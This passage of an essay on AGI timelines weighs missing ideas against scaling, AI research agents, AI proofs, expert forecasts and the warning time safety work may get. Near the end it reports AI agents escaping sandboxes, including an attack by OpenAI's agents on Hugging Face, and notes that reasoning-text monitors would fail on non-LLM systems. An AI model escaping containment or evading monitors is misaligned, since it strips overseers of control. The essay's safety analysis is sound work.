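The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were good and resembled the authors' early ideas, but they tested these in trials too small to be conclusive, dropped them, and turned to weaker ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and did not change its approach again, though it had 110 hours left. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and claimed less. Both finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent.

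A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures, so the software probably wasn't the main problem. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The team also acknowledges that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They add that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may also have lowered the model's score in Epoch's test.

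More recent models do much better at one part of the job, designing experiments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computation than the best human expert to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025. Final scores have improved far more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, probably because even a small rise in score takes a lot more computation once further experiments add little.

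Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal doesn't test this because it gives models the problem. Models look weaker when they have to decide more for themselves. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that all five models fell below the target on a set of 25 machine learning challenges, in which agents had 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success. These findings will probably be out of date soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities are also getting harder to measure.

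### Automated search for better algorithms

AI systems already discover useful algorithms when a computer can score every attempt. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, an LLM proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method from 1969. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%.

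Most such gains are small. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent two days on the training code of nanochat, a small language model project by Andrej Karpathy. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they made training about 11% faster, or roughly half a percent per change. In a public contest to quickly train a model as good as GPT-2, 77 successive records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. AI systems are credited in only four recent improvements, although many of the records were set before agents were very useful.

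These agents also have help that a person looking for a successor to LLMs doesn't have. In a similar contest run by the company Prime Intellect, the agents know from the start that a better method exists.

Anthropic has described this limit in Claude. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's view that Claude can now handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Such work is valuable, but compute-centric forecasts already include it in their efficiency term.

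### How original the AI proofs are

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond small improvements. The clearest example is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a way of writing a candidate answer with so much repetition that checking a few symbols exposes most errors. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She described it as "some crazy recursive construction", different from the field's two familiar codes, which she called the long code and the short code.

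People were also getting closer. Dor Minzer of MIT had spent seven years on related problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts how rumours of the AI proof reached him on September 11. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted 95 pages proving a weaker result, also using a new code, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). So the problem may have been ready to be solved, and the AI may have saved the field years of work rather than generations, though saving years would still have a large effect on a timeline.

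The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture was original in another way, because it made surprising use of an old theory. Erdős's construction can be understood through numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* explains that the model took its key ingredients from algebraic number theory, which studies much richer number systems of this kind. Quanta Magazine notes that people substantially improved the result within weeks.

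One of OpenAI's October results is an algorithm that multiplies two n-by-n grids of numbers in a number of steps proportional to n^2.25, down from about n^2.37. Aaronson says it takes a completely different approach from earlier methods. Algorithms like this are often faster only for grids too large to occur in practice, so it may never speed up a neural network. But these results make it hard to argue that AI systems can only recombine what they have read, so their failures in AI research need another explanation.

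### The cost of checking an idea

The most likely explanation is that a proof checker needs little compute and almost never accepts a false proof, whereas testing an AI idea takes more compute and often gives the wrong result.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a real advance. A small trial passes 80% of real advances, but because of noise it also passes 5% of useless ideas. Of 1,000 proposals, about 50 useless ones and an average of 0.8 real advances will pass, so only about one in 63 of those that pass is real. A second independent trial of those proposals raises that to about one in five. A theorem prover that found correct proofs just as rarely would need no second trial, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs.

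The compute needed to test new ideas depends heavily on the scale of each trial. A thousand trials of 3,000 GPU-hours each take 3 million GPU-hours, which 10,000 chips can supply in under two weeks. A leading AI company could do that. A single training run on 100,000 chips for a month takes 72 million GPU-hours, as many as 24,000 of the smaller trials. If an idea shows its value only at that scale, nobody can test a thousand candidates, no matter how quickly AI systems produce them.

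Even in mathematics, errors go unnoticed when nothing checks every step. Huxiu reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, then withdrew three the next day and corrected 14 because of sign errors. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validation as the new bottleneck for science in general, because agents can propose ideas faster than people can assess them.

AI reviewers might eventually provide a cheaper check. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, and developers could in principle train agents on such reviews. But both papers were bad, so the experiment didn't test whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

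AI research also has fewer precisely stated problems. Twenty-four years before the AI found a proof of his conjecture, Khot had stated exactly what a proof had to establish. The goal of making a model learn on the job has no equally exact definition. Researchers can substitute a benchmark, which gives an automated search a target, but the search may then raise the score without solving the problem.

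### Relativity from the physics of 1911

Hassabis's Einstein Test, deriving general relativity from what people knew by 1911, is a much harder version of Epoch's experiment. Albert Einstein completed the theory in 1915. By 1911 he had realized that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed box, and mathematicians had been studying curved spaces since the 1850s. So most of the parts were available, but the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time was still missing.

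Developers would have to train the system from scratch, because every current model's training data includes text about general relativity. They would also have to exclude any later text that mentions the theory. There is far less writing from before 1911 than a modern LLM normally trains on, so a failure might come from too little data. A success would be much more informative, as long as the examiners didn't give too much away. If they asked for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, for example, they would be choosing Einstein's question for the system.

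Even if an AI system could rediscover general relativity, it might not be able to make similar breakthroughs in AI research. Einstein could check his theory on paper against a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. A new way of training neural networks can't be checked against an existing observation like that, so somebody has to pay for an experiment.

### What AI help does to the wait

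The earlier formulas show how much AI help could shorten the wait. Suppose people find one idea per decade on average, and AI triples that rate after three years. The average number of ideas found in ten years rises from 1 to

0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.4

The chance of finding a single missing idea within ten years is then 1 − e^(−2.4), or 91%, compared with 63% without AI. The median wait falls from 6.9 years to 4.3.

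| Effect of AI on the rate | One idea within four years | One idea within ten years | Two ideas in order within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 63% | 26% |
| Triples after three years | 45% | 91% | 69% |
| Triples after six years | 33% | 83% | 54% |
| Rises by a fifth after three years | 34% | 68% | 32% |

AI help that starts in three years barely changes a forecast for 2030, but it makes waits of more than a decade much less likely. It matters most when several ideas are missing, because more of the search for the later ideas happens at the higher rate. For someone who thinks AI is equally likely to triple the rate or make no difference, the chance of finding one idea within ten years is 77%, the average of 91% and 63%.

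AI could plausibly triple the speed of a research project. If experiments take half of a project's time, and AI makes them 2.3 times as efficient and the rest of the work ten times as fast, the whole project runs 3.7 times as fast. But this brings a breakthrough closer only if someone chooses the right projects.

Finding the missing idea may also require the ability that AI systems lack. Kirgis and colleagues' agents forgot instructions over several days and couldn't reconsider an early idea afresh, which looks a lot like the gap in continual learning. If agents need continual learning to find the idea that would make it possible, people will have to do more of the searching until they find that idea.

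AI should therefore shorten the wait most for ideas that small experiments can test. A thousand variations on Vakde's 67-cent network would cost $670, and an agent could run them without needing more chips. AI would help much less with ideas that work only in the largest models, because agents would have to wait for the same few training runs as human researchers.

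## From a missing idea to a date

Few of the people who say an idea is missing quantify how fast researchers find such ideas. Several have given dates, though, and the earlier formulas convert each date into the arrival rate it implies.

### Dates from people who say ideas are missing

Yann LeCun's forecasts are hard to compare with other people's because they give dates for different events. In October 2024 he said that getting human-level AI to work with world models would take years, perhaps a decade. In January 2025 he gave the LLM paradigm another three to five years, and in 2026 he said LLMs would be largely obsolete within five. The last two forecasts are about replacing LLMs, which could happen long before human-level AI arrives. Currin (2024) reports in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* that LeCun also dislikes the term AGI, because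 he considers human intelligence itself highly specialised.

François Chollet said in August 2025 that he had shortened his estimate for AGI from ten years to five. In October Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who counts continual learning among the missing pieces, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was about a decade away. A month later, on the same podcast, Ilya Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

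Demis Hassabis has revised his date most often. In January 2025 he said AGI was three to five years away. Later that year, in *Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work in the Age of AI*, he gave it "maybe 50% chance" of arriving in the next five to ten years. ThakiCloud's *AGI Is Still Far Off* reports that he repeated five to ten years at Davos in January 2026 and said in May that AGI would probably come within five. According to 澎湃新闻, he had already called that very likely in April, and in June he narrowed his estimate to three to five years, give or take a year. By October his estimate was two to three years.

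His forecasts have become much shorter during 2026, after lengthening the year before. Kanchwala also notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.

| Who | What the date is for | Where and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Human-level AI using world models | Talk, October 2024 | Up to about 2034 |
| LeCun | End of the LLM paradigm | Davos, January 2025 | 2028–2030 |
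| LeCun | LLMs largely obsolete | 2026 | By 2031 |
| Patel | AI that learns a job as a person does | Essay, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 |
| Chollet | AGI, in the sense of learning any skill as efficiently as people | August 2025 | About 2030, previously 2035 |
| Karpathy | AI that can do any economically valuable work as well as people | Dwarkesh Podcast, October 2025 | About 2035 |
| Sutskever | A system that learns as well as a person | Dwarkesh Podcast, November 2025 | 2030–2045 |
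| Hassabis | A system with all of people's cognitive abilities | Davos, January 2026 | 2031–2036 |
| Hassabis | The same | Stanford, June 2026 | 2029–2031 |
| Hassabis | The same | Wall Street Journal, October 2026 | 2028–2029 |

### Dates from people who expect scaling to be enough

Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, which means 2027 or 2028. Ray Kurzweil has long predicted AGI by 2029. In an email quoted in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024), he kept that date and defined AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can. He added that matching the best human poets is a higher bar and might take longer.

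Elon Musk, who now owns an AI company, said in May 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. In the 28 months between the last two predictions, the date slipped by two years, so the predicted wait shrank by only about four months, although the new milestone is also harder.

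In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the same transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. More data has since raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives the summer of 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computation and staff to slow, which would delay the transition unless research done by AI makes up for it.

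Hassabis's latest dates fall inside this group's range, and are closer to Kurzweil's than to Karpathy's.

### The arrival rates these dates imply

Suppose that only the missing ideas remain to be found, and that researchers find them at a constant rate. A median wait of ten years for one idea then implies one idea every 14 years on average (10 ÷ 0.693). If two ideas are missing and one depends on the other, a ten-year median wait for both implies one idea every six years on average (10 ÷ 1.678).

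The last two columns also allow two years to turn the ideas into a working system.

| Median forecast | One idea missing | Two ideas, in order | One idea, plus two years to build | Two ideas, plus two years to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | One per 14 years | One per 6 years | One per 12 years | One per 4.8 years |
| 5 years | One per 7 years | One per 3 years | One per 4.3 years | One per 1.8 years |
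| 3 years | One per 4.3 years | One per 1.8 years | One per 1.4 years | One per 7 months |

As a rough comparison, the landmarks on Scott Alexander's list, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to reasoning models in 2024, came an average of 14 years apart. Since modern deep learning in 2010, the average has been just under five years. The transformer came seven years after deep learning, and reasoning models came seven years after the transformer.

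Karpathy's ten-year timeline therefore doesn't require discoveries to speed up. It matches the long-run average if one idea is missing, and roughly matches the spacing of transformer-sized ideas if two are. Chollet's five-year timeline also fits that spacing if only one idea is missing and developers can use it almost at once. If two ideas are missing, a three-year median would require discoveries to come more than twice as often as they have since 2010, or about eight times as often once building time is included.

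Hassabis's forecast may not require such a high rate, because he isn't sure that anything is missing. In April he gave even odds that no big idea was missing, said that at most two were, and called AGI within five years very likely. Suppose "very likely" means 80%, and one missing idea is as probable as two. Then 50 of the 80 percentage points come from the case in which nothing is missing. The other 30 require an average of one idea every 3.4 years, or every two years if building the system takes two years after the ideas are found. That is faster than the recent average, but the field has grown a lot and AI has started to help with the research.

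If his October figure is a median, we can infer even less from it about how quickly he expects ideas to arrive. Someone who gives even odds that nothing is missing can have a median of three years and still believe that any missing idea would take a century to find.

The number of missing ideas also affects how wide a forecast should be. With one idea and a known rate, the wait has a 10% chance of being shorter than about a tenth of its mean and a 10% chance of being longer than 2.3 times its mean, so the upper end of the 80% range is 22 times the lower end. Sutskever's upper figure is only four times his lower one. If he meant an 80% range, it would fit a wait for about four ideas found one after another, at an average of one every three years. It would also fit two or three ideas followed by two years of building.

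Hassabis's June forecast of three to five years is narrower still. If we also read it as an 80% range, the total time would be that predictable only if about 25 ideas had to be found one after another, or about six if his extra year either way is included. People seldom mean exact 80% ranges when they give such forecasts, but his looks much more like an engineering schedule than a wait for one or two discoveries that nobody knows how to make.

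### Marcus's list for 2029

Gary Marcus prefers to predict what AI will not be able to do by a given year, which makes him easier to check than most critics. On May 31, 2022, the day after Musk's forecast of AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five things that AI would not do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives
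- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or from talking to a non-expert
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks, and Marcus clarified in 2024 that a single system had to do them. After the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others added their own money, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicised the larger offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk did not take it up.

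The letter is also one of the few places where a critic argues for premise 4 directly. Marcus thought AGI would need many new techniques besides deep learning, and that seven years might be too short to invent them and then get them from the laboratory into products. He expected getting them into products to take a long time because nobody had ever fully integrated such a collection of techniques. He pointed to driverless cars, where fixing one problem often creates another and rare situations cause trouble long after the common ones work.

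### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two agreed that an AI doing eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They left out anything that needs a robot. Four of the tasks come from the 2022 list. The other six are to write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without inventing cases, write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make Nobel-calibre discoveries that shift a paradigm. The last three must be done with little or no human help.

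Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. Brundage therefore needed to be at least 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking on money alone. An early snapshot of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) was highly confident that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. On September 2, 2026, six days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, he put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). Each side could now cite evidence on four of the tasks.

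| Task | Case for counting it as done | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Put proofs into checkable form | Claude did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own | The agreed test is 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics |
| Learn a new video game | GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people | Those games are small coloured grids, much simpler than commercial games |
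| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem | A proof can settle a famous question without changing how a science works |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Claude has written millions of lines of Lean that a computer accepted | A theorem has an exact specification, and a non-expert's request does not |

Marcus's zero on proofs now looks wrong, although nobody has run the 20-paper test. Fermat's Last Theorem is far harder to formalize than an ordinary paper. The case of video games is more doubtful. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red for the first time in May, taking about 112,000 steps.

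Much of the remaining dispute is about reliability. The tasks involving films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs all require an AI system to answer reliably or to avoid making things up. Suppose a system writes a brief with no invented cases 95% of the time. A judge who reads one brief will probably pass it, but the chance that 20 in a row will be clean is only 36%. The rules specify the number of trials only for the mathematics, and leave it to the judges for the other tasks.

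A generous judge could pass AI systems on all four of those tasks and all four in the table, which is exactly the eight Brundage needs. He could then win without a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, but only if nothing else fails. A strict judge could pass the same systems on none of the tasks, so Marcus is still the favourite. His winning would be weak evidence of a long wait for AGI, because a system could meet Kurzweil's definition of AGI in 2027 and still write mediocre novels.

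Marcus's position for 2029 is much weaker. Cooking in any kitchen may well remain too hard, but AI needs only three of the other four tasks and has two more years. In the same early Metaculus snapshot, forecasters thought Marcus would probably win the bet for 2027, but they gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030, which would make him wrong about 2029.

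### The forecasters' record

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lends some support to complaints about AI hype. By August 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were Musk's forecast for 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, and five is a very small sample.

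Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reached the opposite conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), after scoring a broader set of forecasts spanning 18 months. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and their error was slight.

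Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most but still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier. He attributes much of the error to his uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

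The biggest forecasting miss was in mathematics, and it is the most relevant one here because many people thought AI would need something new to solve hard open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium problems was about 2054. AI did it in 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

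This record is evidence against long waits for abilities that a computer can test. It is much weaker evidence about continual learning or physical skill, because Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks and revenue. The benchmarks improved along existing trends, so a forecaster could have done well by extrapolating them without any view on missing ideas.

Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts by assuming that what they expect in six months will take six to 18. Applying this rule to forecasts of years is risky, but it gives a sense of the usual error. Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or 2028 to 2035. That range includes the dates from Chollet, Patel and Karpathy, so ordinary optimism could account for most of the gap between them and Hassabis.

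### How much the technical disagreement explains

If researchers kept finding ideas at the transformer's pace, one every seven years, the forecast for AGI would depend heavily on how many ideas are missing. If one idea were missing and the system then took two years to build, AGI would have a 13% chance of arriving within three years. If two ideas were missing and had to be found one after the other, the chance would be 1%. Within ten years, the chances would be 68% and 32%, respectively. Someone who accepted that pace could not consistently believe both that an idea is definitely missing and that AGI will probably arrive by 2029.

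Forecasters who agree about what is missing give very different dates. Karpathy and Hassabis both stress continual learning, but their latest forecasts are about seven years apart. Hassabis named nearly the same missing abilities in January 2026 and in April, but over that period his own forecast shortened from five to ten years away to very likely within five years. He must have changed his mind about how fast the gaps will close, or about whether closing them takes a new idea.

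Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions. LeCun wants machines that understand the physical world at least as well as a cat does, while Amodei's milestone can be met even if people are still better at some tasks. AI systems could meet Amodei's standard in 2028 but not LeCun's until the late 2030s.

The technical disagreement matters more for the most distant dates. Nobody in the scaling camp gives a date like Sutskever's 2045, which makes sense only if a necessary idea might stay undiscovered for a long time. LeCun's view that LLMs must be replaced also justifies a longer wait than Hassabis's view that they need additions. But for dates around 2030, the main dispute is over premise 4. Forecasters who think money and AI assistance have made ideas arrive several times faster can accept that an idea is missing and hardly change their dates.

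## Warning time and safety preparation if an idea is the last obstacle

People who want to make advanced AI safe need time to prepare, and how much notice they will get depends on what the last obstacle is.

If the last obstacle is compute, observers can track its growth for years, because companies order chips and sign power contracts long before they start a training run. Suppose human-level AI needs 1,000 times the computation of today's largest run. At fivefold growth a year, developers would reach that level in a little over four years, and two years earlier they would have reached one twenty-fifth of it. Nobody knows the real requirement, but the systems would visibly improve along the way.

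The missing idea may be found without warning. If the rate of discovery is constant, the chance of finding the idea in the next month is no higher just before the discovery than it was years earlier. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Real searches may offer hints, such as partial solutions in small models, but people often learn only afterwards which hints mattered.

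### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky thinks they were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave.

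Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that no event will bring general agreement that AGI is near. Whatever AI achieves, people can reply that the task was easier than they had thought, and after each breakthrough they still won't know how many more AGI requires. He once asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

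He also argues that even the people closest to a discovery can misjudge it badly. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

Wright's remark comes from a 1908 speech, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, so he was recalling something from seven years earlier. A biographer whom O'Malley quotes in *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not be relied upon* has him saying "a thousand years", on the way home from the 1901 gliding experiments. He may have been expressing discouragement more than making a forecast. Later events support Yudkowsky better. By October 1905 the brothers had an aeroplane that could turn and stay up for half an hour, yet they were still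 unknown to the press and public, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. They made their first official public flights in 1908.

Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague pressed him, put the chance at ten per cent, according to Leo Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. No one at Columbia University, where they worked, had yet tested whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Szilard and a colleague saw the neutrons on March 3, 1939, and Fermi's own experiment soon showed them too. Fermi's pessimism soon gave way, and he spent months working with Szilard towards a chain reaction. The reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", as Wattenberg (1993) notes in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*.

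Szilard would have been a better example for Yudkowsky. He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but on December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea because he couldn't make it work. Within weeks he learned that German chemists had split uranium.

Physicists had almost no warning of the crucial discovery, but they then had nearly four years between the first detection of neutrons from fission and a working reactor. Governments used the early part of that time poorly. Fermi briefed a US Navy committee in 1939, and nothing came of it. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 2, didn't reach him until October.

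Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, replied that even real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in a group stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. She thinks concern usually grows as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early.

Events since 2017 partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. Gary Marcus compared the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Deep Blue's chess victory, which Yudkowsky had used as an example of a feat people could explain away by saying the task was easy. But Demis Hassabis now says publicly that AGI is two to three years away, whereas Yudkowsky had expected even "ten years" to remain embarrassing to say until very near the end. Concern grew much as Grace described, because people could watch LLMs improve. That process would give much less warning if the last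 idea came from research that few people were following.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new method could use immediately. It grows while researchers search for the method. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, a method found four years from now will have about 625 times as much computation available as one found today. With twofold growth, it will have 16 times as much.

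An overhang can remove the warning that gradual improvement would otherwise give. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) estimated that a Go program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. At fivefold growth a year, developers would wait between two and three and a half years for that much computation. If they already had the chips, the improvement could take only as long as the training runs.

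The overhang could also be smaller than the growth figures suggest. If the idea takes a long time because LLMs have stalled, investors may stop paying for new data centres, although the existing chips would remain and probably be cheap to rent.

### A small team or a gradual climb

Byrnes, who argued that LLMs lack the brain's way of learning, expects an extreme overhang. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. His evidence is that the brain's design must fit in the genome, and that people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. In June 2025 he guessed that somebody would find a comparable algorithm in 5 to 25 years.

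More unusually, Byrnes expects the step from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI to one that far exceeds people in essentially every field to take zero to 30 person-years of research, over two years at most. The scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step. LLMs became useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so it would seem weak compared with an LLM until it had solved most of the hard problems. Byrnes therefore thinks a small group could reach superintelligence before anyone had put a weaker version to use.

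The same commenter replied that weak versions of a technology normally come first, and that developers would combine them with LLMs and train them on human examples to make them useful sooner. The core of an LLM is simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, yet today's models took years of work to develop. The commenter expects someone with a very large cluster to automate much of AI research with an inefficient version more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

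This is a good reason to expect at least some warning, but the history of neural networks only partly supports it. Convolutional networks could read handwritten digits more than 20 years before they won major image-recognition contests. Much of that time was spent waiting for faster chips, and a new method might not have to wait for them.

Yann LeCun agrees with Byrnes that LLMs are a dead end, but he said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024 that advanced AI would arrive gradually and that researchers would add guardrails as their systems improved. He proposes systems that would plan towards goals that engineers set, and he thinks engineers can include safety limits among those goals.

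He is also relaxed about recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from their sandboxes (isolated test environments), including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He may be right about the cause, but if large companies with years of LLM experience build leaky sandboxes, a small team testing an unfamiliar method could easily do the same.

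LeCun's own research is better evidence for a gradual arrival. JEPA dates from 2022, its successes and failures on robots are public, and investors put over $1 billion into his company before it had a product. We would have several years' notice of a successor that developed this way. Nobody knows whether JEPA is the right successor, though, and the right one may attract less attention.

### The delay from idea to impact

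Even if an idea arrives without warning, people have some time before it changes much outside the laboratory. That delay was far shorter for reasoning models than for the transformer.

| Event | Date | Time since the idea became public |
|---|---|---|
| Google publishes the transformer | June 2017 | — |
| OpenAI releases GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | 3 years |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
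| OpenAI releases o1-preview, a reasoning model | September 2024 | — |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot publish similar methods | January 2025 | 4 months |
| LLMs solve five of six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 10 months |
| OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | 2 years |

Scott Alexander expects a short delay between the discovery of a new AI paradigm and its use at scale. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and "we've already scaled up." If somebody found a new paradigm in 2030, he argues, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

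He is probably right about the direction, but scaling explains less of those five years than he suggests. Nearly half of them came after GPT-3. ChatGPT's first model descended from GPT-3, and much of the work in between went into training models to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Reasoning models could build on that work because they were an addition to LLMs, but a replacement for LLMs might need its own version of that work.

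Several other things could slow a new method down:

- Today's chips and software suit transformers and might run it badly.
- Companies would have to take chips away from products that earn money.
- Large training runs fail in ways that small ones don't, and engineers would have to learn how to prevent this for the new method.
- If the system learns by handling real objects, extra chips can't make a cup fall faster, although more robots would help.

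A delay of months therefore seems plausible if the idea adds to LLMs, and a year or more if it replaces them. Outsiders may have only part of that time as warning. Journalists reported on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI in November 2023, ten months before the company released o1-preview.

### Which safety work carries over

Safety work that concerns what an AI system does should mostly stay useful if AI methods change. A test of whether a system can break into a server still applies however the system is built, and so does a secure sandbox. A government agency with skilled staff, legal powers and industry contacts takes years to build and doesn't depend on the transformer. Incident reports record what went wrong, so people can learn from them without understanding the algorithm.

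Testing, security and incident reporting would all need changes. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning may later work out something it didn't understand when developers tested it. This would also apply to an LLM that gained continual learning, so developers would have to repeat their tests after release. They would also have to protect the idea as well as the weights, because a rival who knew the idea and could train a system cheaply would not need to steal the weights. Incident reporting helps only if weaker systems cause smaller incidents first, and on Byrnes's account there may be no weaker systems in use.

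Techniques that depend on how LLMs work are more likely to stop working if AI systems are built differently. Developers monitor agents partly by reading the models' written reasoning. A JEPA plans by comparing long lists of numbers, so a monitor would have no text to read. Researchers have also learned to identify some concepts inside LLMs from patterns in their internal activity. They could try the same methods on another kind of network, but they would have to find its concepts from scratch. If Hassabis is right that the missing ideas will be additions, much more of this work will remain useful than if LeCun or Byrnes is right.

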